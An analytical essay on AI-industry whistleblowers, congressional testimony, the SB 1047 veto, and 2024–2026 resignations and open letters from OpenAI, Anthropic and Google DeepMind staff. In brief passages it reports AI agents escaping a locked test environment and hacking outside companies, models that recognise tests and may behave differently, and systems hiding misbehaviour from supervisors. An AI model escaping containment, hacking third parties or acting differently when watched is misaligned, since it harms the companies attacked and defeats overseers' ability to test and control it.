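Margaret Mitchell had been a researcher at Microsoft and then, from 2016, at Google, where she started the Ethical AI team. Her *Written Testimony* (Mitchell, 2024) traces her concerns to 2015, when she showed an image-captioning system photographs of an oil depot explosion that had wounded dozens of people. The system commented on how great the scene was, because its training data leaned towards cheerful remarks.

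Mitchell said that promotions and raises at Google went to people who launched things. Preventing harm didn't count, because nobody earns a promotion for "the bad headlines that never exist". She and her colleagues worked around this by inventing model cards, which a team could launch. These documents set out what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people.

Harris had worked on civic integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent Meta from 2018 to 2023, and told the senators that neither team still existed. Early on, an acquaintance told him they never joined such teams because they would have nothing to show at a performance review. He also said that people in at least two of the biggest technology companies used a metaphor in which regulators are a bear chasing the companies. The bear eats the slowest, so a company only needs to do slightly better on safety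 than its worst competitor.

In 2018, Facebook decided to show people fewer viral videos. TikTok filled the gap, and Facebook and Instagram later promoted much the same videos to win users back. Harris took this as proof that voluntary self-regulation does not work. One case can't prove that, but it does show how a competitor can undo a company's restraint.

The witnesses' accounts of incentives corroborated each other well. They had worked at different companies and on different products, yet all described safety staff who lacked the time, status or influence to change a launch. But Mitchell's and Harris's experience was partly in image captioning and social media, so it is weaker evidence about how frontier AI companies handle their most capable models.

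### What they asked for, and where they disagreed

Blumenthal and Hawley had drafted a legislative framework with licences for developers of high-risk AI, an independent oversight body, liability for harm and labels on AI-generated content. Harris endorsed it almost entirely, and wanted no exemption for models that anyone can download. Saunders asked for independent oversight and for outside testing before and after release, with the results shared. Toner proposed six lighter measures: transparency rules, research funding, independent audits, whistleblower protection, more technical staff in government and clearer liability. Mitchell prioritised research grants and compulsory documentation, especially of training data.

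Saunders, Toner and Mitchell all wanted better protection for whistleblowers. Saunders asked for a clear point of contact in government and for protection when employees report risks to society that break no law. Toner pointed out that employees currently have to guess whether a worry about AI is enough of a financial issue to fall under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Mitchell considered the existing protections "virtually meaningless", because most American employers can dismiss people at will and deny that it is retaliation. If she is right, protecting more kinds of disclosure will not help much unless employees can also prove why they lost their jobs.

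The witnesses disagreed more about AGI. Toner and Saunders focused their testimony on it, and Toner argued that policymakers should not dwell on definitions when companies were spending billions of dollars to build it. Mitchell said she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean for AI. She suspected that pursuing it was misguided, and preferred models built for specific tasks, which researchers can test more rigorously. Harris, who worked on bias, elections and harm to children, told Blumenthal that the date AGI arrived might not matter much. At conferences run by Stuart Russell's laboratory, he had met hundreds of people who feared that AI would wipe out humanity, and found that they wanted nearly the same laws as he did.

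Mitchell also thought that the solutions to present harms and existential risk were "largely the same". She argued that models are most likely to do harm when their training data contain something similar, so a proper science of training data could predict both kinds of harm. Her reasoning depends on whether models can produce things with no counterpart in the data, which she acknowledged researchers dispute. Saunders worried about systems that find novel ways to manipulate their supervisors or hide misbehaviour until release. Inspecting the data might not reveal such a system in advance. Labels on deepfakes, another shared proposal, would not stop someone from stealing a model. So although the witnesses agreed on audits and liability, they might have disagreed about what the auditors should look for.

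Some of the senators' questions were about harms that were already happening, such as election deepfakes, unpaid use of journalism and sexual images of children. Harris criticised the AI company Hugging Face for continuing to host versions of an image generator that Stanford researchers had said was trained on child abuse material. Mitchell, now the company's chief ethics scientist, replied that she hadn't known.

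### OpenAI's objections to SB 1047 and the reply

California's legislature had meanwhile passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of advanced models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to switch their models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held developers liable if their models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety.

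Many companies fought SB 1047. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Meta warned the bill would deter innovation, and that Google warned it would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), published by the trade group NetChoice, objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

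OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. Jason Kwon, who three months earlier had taken the blame for how long the company's exit terms had lasted, signed the letter and did not mention the bill's whistleblower provisions. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), two of the people the exit terms had threatened, responded the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, telling Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the legislature that they were "disappointed but not surprised".

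Kwon argued that national security risks, such as biological weapons, belong with federal agencies that have the expertise, and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists. Saunders and Kokotajlo replied that existing federal efforts neither protected whistleblowers nor stopped a company from releasing a dangerous product. They said Congress had shown no willingness to act and could override California's law if it ever did. This is a good answer to the demand for federal rules, but they did not address the competition for specialists.

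They were more convincing in answering Kwon's warning that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. The bill would apply to anyone doing business in the state, even if they were based elsewhere, and OpenAI had made similar threats over the European Union's AI Act without leaving. They also noted that companies including OpenAI had already voluntarily promised to do most of what the bill required. A company that intends to keep such promises has less reason to fear a law that enforces them. OpenAI responded that the two men had misrepresented its position, according to TechCrunch's *Disappointed but not surprised*.

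Very little of this required inside knowledge. The press had already reported the letter's charges about OpenAI's exit agreements, its launch in India, a security breach and the dismissal of a colleague partly for raising security concerns. Saunders and Kokotajlo added their willingness to vouch for the reports by name.

Saunders and Kokotajlo had also softened one demand. The "Right to Warn" letter called for protecting employees who go public after other channels fail. SB 1047 protected only disclosures to government officials, and they now praised this as part of a careful balance with companies' intellectual property.

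### The employees' statement of 9 September

About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta then urged Newsom to sign, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113, and the campaign for the bill later claimed more than 120, perhaps because people kept signing. By either count, about nine times as many people signed as in June. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah, the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI, and Jan Leike, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

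The signers said that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for these risks. The first claim is a forecast, while the second is about the signers' own work and carries more weight because it contradicts the idea that the bill asked for something impractical.

Signing was riskier for current employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, who were defying their employers, than for Anthropic's staff, whose company had asked for amendments and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance. The statement came too late to influence the legislature, which had already passed the bill, and Newsom was hearing from many other people. *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist*, a post thanking supporters, reported more than 4,000 calls to the governor's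 office that month.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September, twelve days after the Senate hearing. His message gave three main reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. This could give the public "a false sense of security".
- It ignored how people used a system, for example whether they deployed it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and so applied stringent standards to even basic functions of a large model.
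- Regulation had to rest on evidence about AI systems and their capabilities, and had to keep pace with the technology.

He rejected OpenAI's central argument, writing that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing. He also disagreed with anyone who thought there was no problem to solve. His second reason is much closer to the complaint in NetChoice's letter that the bill targeted models instead of misuse.

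Newsom did not dispute the insiders' claims that companies rush their testing, neglect security and break their own procedures when money is at stake. He agreed that the state needed safety protocols and could not wait for a catastrophe, but he did not explain how the public should be protected from such behaviour in the meantime. The rules he preferred, based on how models are used, would also miss the danger Saunders had described to the Senate, that someone could steal a model before it is deployed.

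The point about small models is reasonable, but it supports covering more models, and the insiders' evidence was about the largest ones. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) objected that the "safeguards and policies" Newsom described mostly meant having a safety policy, publishing it and following it, which would make "stringent standards" an exaggeration.

Newsom's demand for evidence is the strongest part of his message. The insiders had offered forecasts, press reports and a few first-hand observations, and Toner herself had told the Senate that the science of measuring AI risks was extremely immature. Unlike Newsom, she concluded that governments should not wait for the science, because companies were deploying these systems to hundreds of millions of people without waiting for it. The bill would also have produced some of the missing evidence by making developers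 disclose their safety plans and protecting employees who reported that a model was dangerous.

Newsom did not mention those employees in his veto message. His objections would hardly have applied to a bill that only protected whistleblowers, but he had to accept or reject SB 1047 as a whole. According to a California State Senate press release, he instead convened a group of experts to advise on frontier AI. Whistleblower protections returned the following year in SB 53.

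## Public resignations, and employees who spoke without leaving

Public resignations have mostly supplied opinions rather than the evidence Newsom wanted AI regulation to be based on. Between 2024 and 2026, a series of researchers left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and publicly explained why. Most described priorities they disagreed with and revealed few new facts. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people signed a joint letter without leaving their jobs. It asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible.

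### Leaving with a complaint but few new facts

Jan Leike was OpenAI's head of alignment and led its Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever. On 17 May 2024, the day Piper's first article appeared, he explained on X why he had resigned. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His main new claim was that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. He gave no figures, but OpenAI's records could confirm or refute this, which makes it more useful than the rest of the thread.

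Leike wanted OpenAI to put far more effort into security, monitoring and alignment. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it, but he didn't promise anything that an outsider could check.

Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, was one of two researchers who left within days of each other in February 2026. He posted a farewell letter saying that the world was "in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions, at Anthropic and elsewhere, but he described no incident and proposed no change in policy. CNN reported that Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

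Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned over the company's decision to test advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in The New York Times that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what people tell chatbots about their health, relationships and beliefs. She expected the first advertisements to follow the company's published rules, which kept them separate from the chatbot's answers, but doubted that later ones would. Her alternatives included using profits from business customers to pay for free access, and giving an independent body binding control over how OpenAI used people's data.

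Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, described the people who left that week as researchers "tasked with building safety guardrails". That description fits Sharma, but Hitzig was objecting to a business model, so a campaign that counts both departures as warnings of catastrophe overcounts.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and gave his reasons in The Atlantic. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, quotes his main complaint, that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. His main example was OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. OpenAI had disclosed such a case in July, in which its agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging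 Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Robinson's remedy was more concrete than Leike's. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which rely on slow planning and layers of backup so that a single human mistake can't cause a disaster. The comparison is limited because nuclear engineers understand their reactors much better than AI researchers understand their models, though slow planning and backup are probably more valuable when people understand a system poorly.

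OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That same week it had shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. That decision is evidence in OpenAI's favour, but it doesn't settle Robinson's complaint, which was about the company's routine work as well as its launch decisions.

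### Turner and Google's Pentagon contract

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, quit in 2026 after Google reached an agreement with the Pentagon. Early that year, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products. Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed, according to Fortune (2026). In July, Turner published a long account, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026).

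His complaint was that the contract put no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. DeepMind and its co-founders, including its chief executive Demis Hassabis, had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner described several things that outsiders could not have seen:

- Senior managers told him throughout March that Google would not accept an "all lawful use" deal. He sent some of them a memo arguing that it would.
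- About 250 colleagues signed a petition he had organised, asking Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to resist such a deal.
- Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for a better contract and sent it to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. He never received an assessment from them.
- Google did not announce the deal to its own staff. Turner heard about it in a group chat at 11:45 one night.

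Turner proposed that Google rule out targeting without human control and mass profiling, while still allowing uses such as missile defence. The chief scientist would appoint a seven-member body to review contracts, with two seats for Google's cloud business. Executives could overrule it, but a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose that they had. Turner wanted to make it harder for Google to break a promise quietly, because he thought it had already done so once. Its 2018 principles ruled out weapons and some surveillance, and in February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the announcement of a new version without those prohibitions.

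Hassabis nevertheless told staff that the principles "haven't changed", and that the test was whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. Turner replied that someone who decides case by case has no principle to violate. Turner is right that the text changed, as a comparison of the two versions shows. Hassabis may have meant that the company's underlying values had not changed, but staff who had relied on the written prohibitions no longer had them.

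The rest of the essay is harder to verify. The New York Times had reported on the petition, and Turner published a general version of his proposal. But readers have only Turner's word for what managers told him in private, and he warned that they could not check these descriptions and should "weight them accordingly". He also took no part in negotiating the contract. He believes Dean never threatened to resign, but he inferred this from the lack of binding terms. Dean left Google in August. Turner added a note praising him for leaving, but acknowledged that no public information linked his departure to the Pentagon.

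Other people resigned over military contracts and revealed less. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security, told colleagues in a letter that Google's management had "lost its moral compass", according to TechRadar. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, had left in March over that company's own Pentagon deal but expressed respect for Altman. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Turner wrote that some analysts had found wide loopholes in the agreement's wording. He later testified at a New York City Council hearing in October.

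### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks, and who signed

The joint letter, published on 28 July 2026, is a few sentences long, and Mowshowitz reproduces it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers wrote that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that society might need to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

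The signers wanted the ability to slow down but did not yet ask anyone to do so. They did not specify what the tools would be. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the public list from the first day, counted 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. Mowshowitz quotes estimates by Andrew Trask of the share of each company's staff who had signed by that evening, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn:

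| Company | Signers in the first-day copy | Estimated share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% (of Google DeepMind) |
| Meta | 62 | no estimate |

The remaining 18 worked at companies such as Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon. Mowshowitz noted the absence of xAI, which was by then part of SpaceX. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to Willison.

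The shares are small, but the signers included many of the most senior people in the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did several of his co-founders. Other signers included Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Leike and Jacob Coxon signed as Anthropic employees, and Coxon resigned six weeks later.

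### How far the letter criticised employers

The letter is mild as criticism of the companies. On 4 June, Anthropic had itself called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios, and both companies endorsed it. Most of the signers in 2026 were taking a position their chief executives had already stated, whereas staff at OpenAI, Google and Meta had defied their employers in 2024 to support SB 1047.

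The sentence about competition may accurately describe the companies' position, but they can also use it as an excuse for continuing work they consider dangerous and for placing the responsibility on governments.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, called the statement "softpedaling". It opens by saying that AI could create a much better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares objected that engineers who thought a bridge might well collapse would not begin by praising the commute. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was vague but thought this was deliberate and right, because a blunter statement would have attracted fewer and less important signers. Both are probably right. The vague wording made the statement better evidence of how many insiders were worried, but it also made their specific concerns harder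 to identify.

Seventy people in the first-day copy added personal comments, some of them much sharper. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal". Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, had seen the pace pressure companies to cut corners on safety, but did not think current progress was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. Danny Sawyer of Google thought a badly designed attempt at pacing could do more harm than good.

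A few comments included first-hand evidence. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the initial training of Anthropic's models, wrote that the models did more of this work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. Alex Cloud, a researcher there, described going from writing code to giving Claude instructions within a year. Both accounts bear directly on the letter's main premise, and many more like them, with figures, would have been useful.

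Employees writing alone could go further than the joint letter did. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", a claim that included OpenAI (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, addressed an open letter to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) wrote that he had played down the risks for years because he loved his work and did not want to believe it could do harm. He suspected that many people at AI companies were now doing the same.

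Bengio said he wasn't judging those who stayed, and granted that they had far more information and resources than the public. But he thought their safety work was not slowing the race enough, partly because it conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He did not expect governments to regulate in time, and rejected each company's claim that it had to get there first because only it would behave well. He had also told Fortune (2026) in January that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic thought they had to remain at the frontier to do any good.

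He was also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. It had just secured more than $200 million from Canada and Germany, and he wrote that it lacked time and people. He therefore has an interest in persuading researchers to move. But the offer also weakens an obvious objection to resigning, because a safety researcher who leaves a company can still work on safety.

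Joe Benton left Anthropic in late August to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He wanted companies to report near-misses and let outsiders check whether they met minimum safety standards. He revealed no particular incident at Anthropic, but reported that many of his former colleagues were terrified of what they were building.

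### The case for staying

Benton's colleagues told him they stayed because less conscientious people would replace them if they left. This argument is plausible for jobs that many people can do, but weaker for the few employees whom a company would struggle to replace.

About a month after Bengio's letter, the influential blogger Scott Alexander made a broader case in an essay against "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) writes that Alexander wanted the more careful companies to keep the option of building very powerful AI well ahead of everyone else, using the lead to make it safer, and releasing it only when a reckless competitor was about to catch up. Alexander also supports campaigning for a global pause, so he was mainly opposing people who want to rely on resignations and publicity.

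Decker (2026) gave an economic version of the argument in *Three Points About AI Safety*. He argued that monitoring and delay cost money, and that only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them. In his view, if the leaders paused, those behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize sponsored the post and advertised jobs in it, though Decker said his views were independent.

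Both arguments depend on the leading company using its lead to improve safety. Buterin objected that a plan for the good people to accelerate now and be careful later looks, in practice, just like a plan to accelerate. Pachocki's warning suggests that OpenAI was close to the front and still moving at a pace that its chief scientist thought it could not responsibly keep up for long.

There is better evidence that insiders can influence particular decisions. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026), based on Axios reporting, described top researchers as pushing executives towards stronger safety measures. It reported that companies had competed so hard for these researchers that some pay packages reached hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also supports the case for staying, because someone inside the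 company had to test the model and report that it had failed.

Turner's experience shows both the value and the limits of inside pressure. He recruited eight of the 18 Google DeepMind employees, including Dean, who signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported that the signatures made some officials more wary of relying on Google, but Google still signed the contract. Turner concluded that if a "seat at the table" could not produce one binding restriction in such a clear case, it was unlikely to do so later. His conclusion is a little too strong, since he also noted that Google had stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review.

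Turner also guessed that Google could ignore a threat to leave from a hundred ordinary engineers, but not from Dean. A threat from a larger group of senior people might also fail, because management could offer some of them big retention bonuses and leave the others unsure who was still committed. If he was right, Bengio's call would put the most pressure on companies if it reached a few people who are very hard to replace. For most other safety staff, leaving probably has little direct effect, and the better reasons to go are to speak freely or to do more useful work elsewhere.

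Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thought it obvious that quitting while raising the alarm works. It can prompt others to speak. Benton wrote his post when he did because Coxon had resigned that week. Getting a company to change course is much harder, and neither Leike's resignation nor Turner's clearly did so.

### What each route costs in credibility

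People who leave lose access to new information and usually remain bound by confidentiality. Their next job can also make them look less impartial. Leike went to a competitor, and Benton joined an organisation that becomes more important as demand for outside checks grows. Turner did not have this problem, since he turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his essay.

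Employees who resign also attract personal attacks. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) wrote that after Coxon's resignation, accounts on X accused former employees and others who warn about AI of being part of a paid influence campaign. Johnston argued that industry insiders and political groups were amplifying these accusations for their own reasons. It is fair to scrutinize how safety campaigns are funded, but their funding doesn't affect whether Google's contract contains a binding restriction.

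People who stay know more about what is happening now, but they still draw a salary and often hold equity. Staying also seems to contradict their warnings. Buterin thought it natural to ask whether people who sincerely expect catastrophe and keep building belonged to "some kind of death cult". Turner made a similar point about colleagues who had pledged never to support autonomous weapons and then stayed at Google after it signed. He argued that each such episode leads companies and governments to take the next pledge less seriously.

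A signature is weaker evidence of an employee's sincerity if the chief executive has signed too. Nearly a quarter of the July signers still withheld their names, which suggests that many employees did not feel entirely safe. Named employees who criticised their own company in the comments probably took a bigger risk, and their words deserve more weight than the letter.

Employees who resign and those who stay can make up for some of each other's weaknesses as witnesses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that Coxon's resignation differed from earlier ones because important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. Unlike Coxon, those colleagues could still see what the company was doing.

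## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, September 2026

Coxon's warning reached far more people than any earlier one but disclosed very little. He was 27 and had worked for three years on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text and other data. He spent most of that time at OpenAI and told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months.

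### The first week

The subject was already in the news. On Sunday 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a warning about racing towards AI that builds improved versions of itself. Nolan reports that on Tuesday 8 September, OpenAI briefed journalists on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. OpenAI also told them that in late August it had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model.

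Coxon posted seven messages on X that evening. In the first, he said that he had resigned, that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives". Eighteen minutes earlier, the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive report quoting him, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog.

Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits* reported that the first message had 86 million views by Wednesday morning. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) said the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The number of people was probably smaller, because X counts views and one person can view a post several times. By 13 September, paddo counted 169 million views and 164,000 reposts.

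On Wednesday two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with much of the thread, and Coxon gave Axios an interview about his equity. By Thursday he had appeared on CBS News, critics were asking who had helped him, and senators had begun to respond. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) soon credited him with reviving a bipartisan bill. On Sunday 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he mostly agreed with Coxon.

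### What Coxon claimed

The thread mixed a few facts with a description of what colleagues believed and a forecast:

| Kind of claim | What Coxon wrote | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported fact | He had done pretraining research at both companies. Executives "express fear privately" but choose sensible-sounding words for the press. | Employment records; other people who heard the private remarks |
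| Colleagues' beliefs | People building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. OpenAI's staff have not "deeply internalized" the stakes. Anthropic's staff have, but think that nobody else will act responsibly. | The colleagues' own statements, or a survey of staff |
| Forecast | AI systems will soon be superhuman, able to "hack anything" and to acquire real power and resources. | Only later events |

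His main accusation, that the companies are irresponsible, is a judgement that depends on all three. Coxon told Mills in the interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would come next, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing its models. He was accusing Anthropic of taking part in a race that he thought nobody could run safely, rather than of breaking a particular rule or promise.

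Hardly any of the forecast was new. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counted at least four earlier departures or mass statements over safety since 2023, beginning with Geoffrey Hinton's exit from Google. Hinton put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. Nolan points to a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The figure was 10 percent for a question specifically about people losing control of advanced AI.

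Coxon's description of life inside the companies contained somewhat more new information. He told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. He also said it was now "just a daily fact" that models recognise when someone is testing them. If a model behaves differently when it notices a test, passing that test is weaker evidence than it seems.

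His claim about what executives say in private would have been more striking a year earlier. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) noted that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, had said only days before that AI was entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase. Some executives may well have been toning down their fears in public, but by September 2026 OpenAI's leaders were openly expressing at least some of theirs.

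### Hubinger, Marks and the colleagues who agreed

Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote in his reply that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track to" do so.

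The Center for AI Safety's newsletter for September 2026, *AISN #81*, reported the same estimate together with Hubinger's judgement that current models are low-risk. The two views are compatible because the 10 percent covers ten years of further development, in which companies may build systems that nobody knows how to align. Quoting only the estimate makes Hubinger sound much more worried about existing chatbots than he was.

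Other details got lost in the retelling. Coxon had said that AI's builders think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, or around 2030, whereas Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. Stanciuc wrote that Anthropic was not on a path to finding a plan, which is much stronger than "not clearly on track". The News International wrote that Hubinger had confirmed Coxon's "allegations". Hubinger had confirmed what people at Anthropic believe, but he also said the company was trying its best, so he had not confirmed that it was acting irresponsibly.

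Marks leads another safety team at Anthropic and was writing in a personal capacity. His post set out an argument that Coxon's thread had mostly assumed. Marks wrote that:

- extinction, or something similarly bad, could happen in the next few years, and more senior employees are generally more concerned about it;
- companies continue partly for commercial reasons, and partly because they think they are racing against less responsible developers;
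- nobody can program an AI system to behave well in the way they would program ordinary software, and current methods can "nudge" it but cannot robustly align it;
- the plan, "insofar as there is a plan", is for AI systems to become good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align today's models.

The last point is the most informative because it describes a strategy outsiders can examine. The obvious difficulty is that a slightly misaligned model would be doing the aligning, and people might not be able to tell whether it had done so properly. Marks did not claim the strategy would fail. He stayed at Anthropic because he hoped his work would make extinction less likely.

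Associated Press correctly counted two current employees who agreed with Coxon. Press reports often list Joe Benton as a third because he called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", but he had already left the company.

Even two replies, from Hubinger and Marks, made a big difference, because Coxon's central claim was about what people inside the companies believe, and those people could confirm it just by saying so. Unlike Coxon, Hubinger and Marks worked on safety and had no departure to justify. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who is sceptical of such warnings, found their replies more shocking than the resignation, because former employees had made claims like Coxon's before.

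They probably took some risk too. Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing to go public, possibly as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Few companies would want a senior scientist to announce then that their main product might eventually kill everyone and that there was no plan to prevent it. But Amodei had signed the July letter on pacing AI, so Anthropic's staff had good reason to think that the company would tolerate such posts. The same post from someone at a company that dismissed these fears would have been braver, and stronger evidence of sincerity.

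According to paddo, Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which many people privately share a view but keep quiet because others seem to disagree, until a few open statements make it safe for the rest to speak. The term fits only partly, because the July letter had already made many employees' concern public. But the letter was much milder than what people began to say under their own names in September, which was that they might all die.

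At OpenAI, Pachocki responded that the moment called for "extreme caution", and two members of its safety staff wrote in a personal capacity that AI companies should slow down. Their posts supported Coxon's conclusion but, if anything, are mild evidence against his claim that OpenAI staff did not really take in what was at stake, though three people are a small sample of a staff of several thousand.

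### How Anthropic and OpenAI responded

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered the Associated Press on the first day. Anthropic then told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to paddo, while OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets. Anthropic's statement did not address the thread. Coxon had not said that Anthropic's safeguards were worse than other companies', and safeguards can be among the strongest in an industry and still be inadequate.

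On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace of development. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

paddo compared the essay with the thread and found that the two men agreed about the danger but not about what to do. Coxon's sixth post said that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Coxon also thought that no private company should take a decision of this size alone, whereas in Amodei's plan Anthropic would set its own pace and invite outside evaluators to watch.

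paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". The comparison is fair, but the conclusion is too harsh. A chief executive who says this shortly before a share sale gives investors a reason to hesitate, and five days after the resignation it was too early to know what would change. It is true, though, that agreeing with a critic is a very effective way to take the heat out of the criticism. Reporters could no longer write that Anthropic was denying the danger, and Coxon's more awkward question, whether Anthropic should be building these systems at all, got less attention.

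### Is it marketing?

AI companies have sometimes emphasised the dangers of their own technology, and sceptics suspect they do this to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon anticipated this suspicion, writing that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives, if anything, play down their fears in public.

He gave a second reply when he spoke to Mills. Anthropic's stock starts to vest only after six months, so he had left with none and, he said, had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* observed that this made it harder to dismiss him by pointing to his motives.

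Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, so he could have gained if frightening talk raises the value of AI companies in general. But he had just accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives and suggested that governments might have to ban it from improving its models, which would be an unlikely way to raise its share price.

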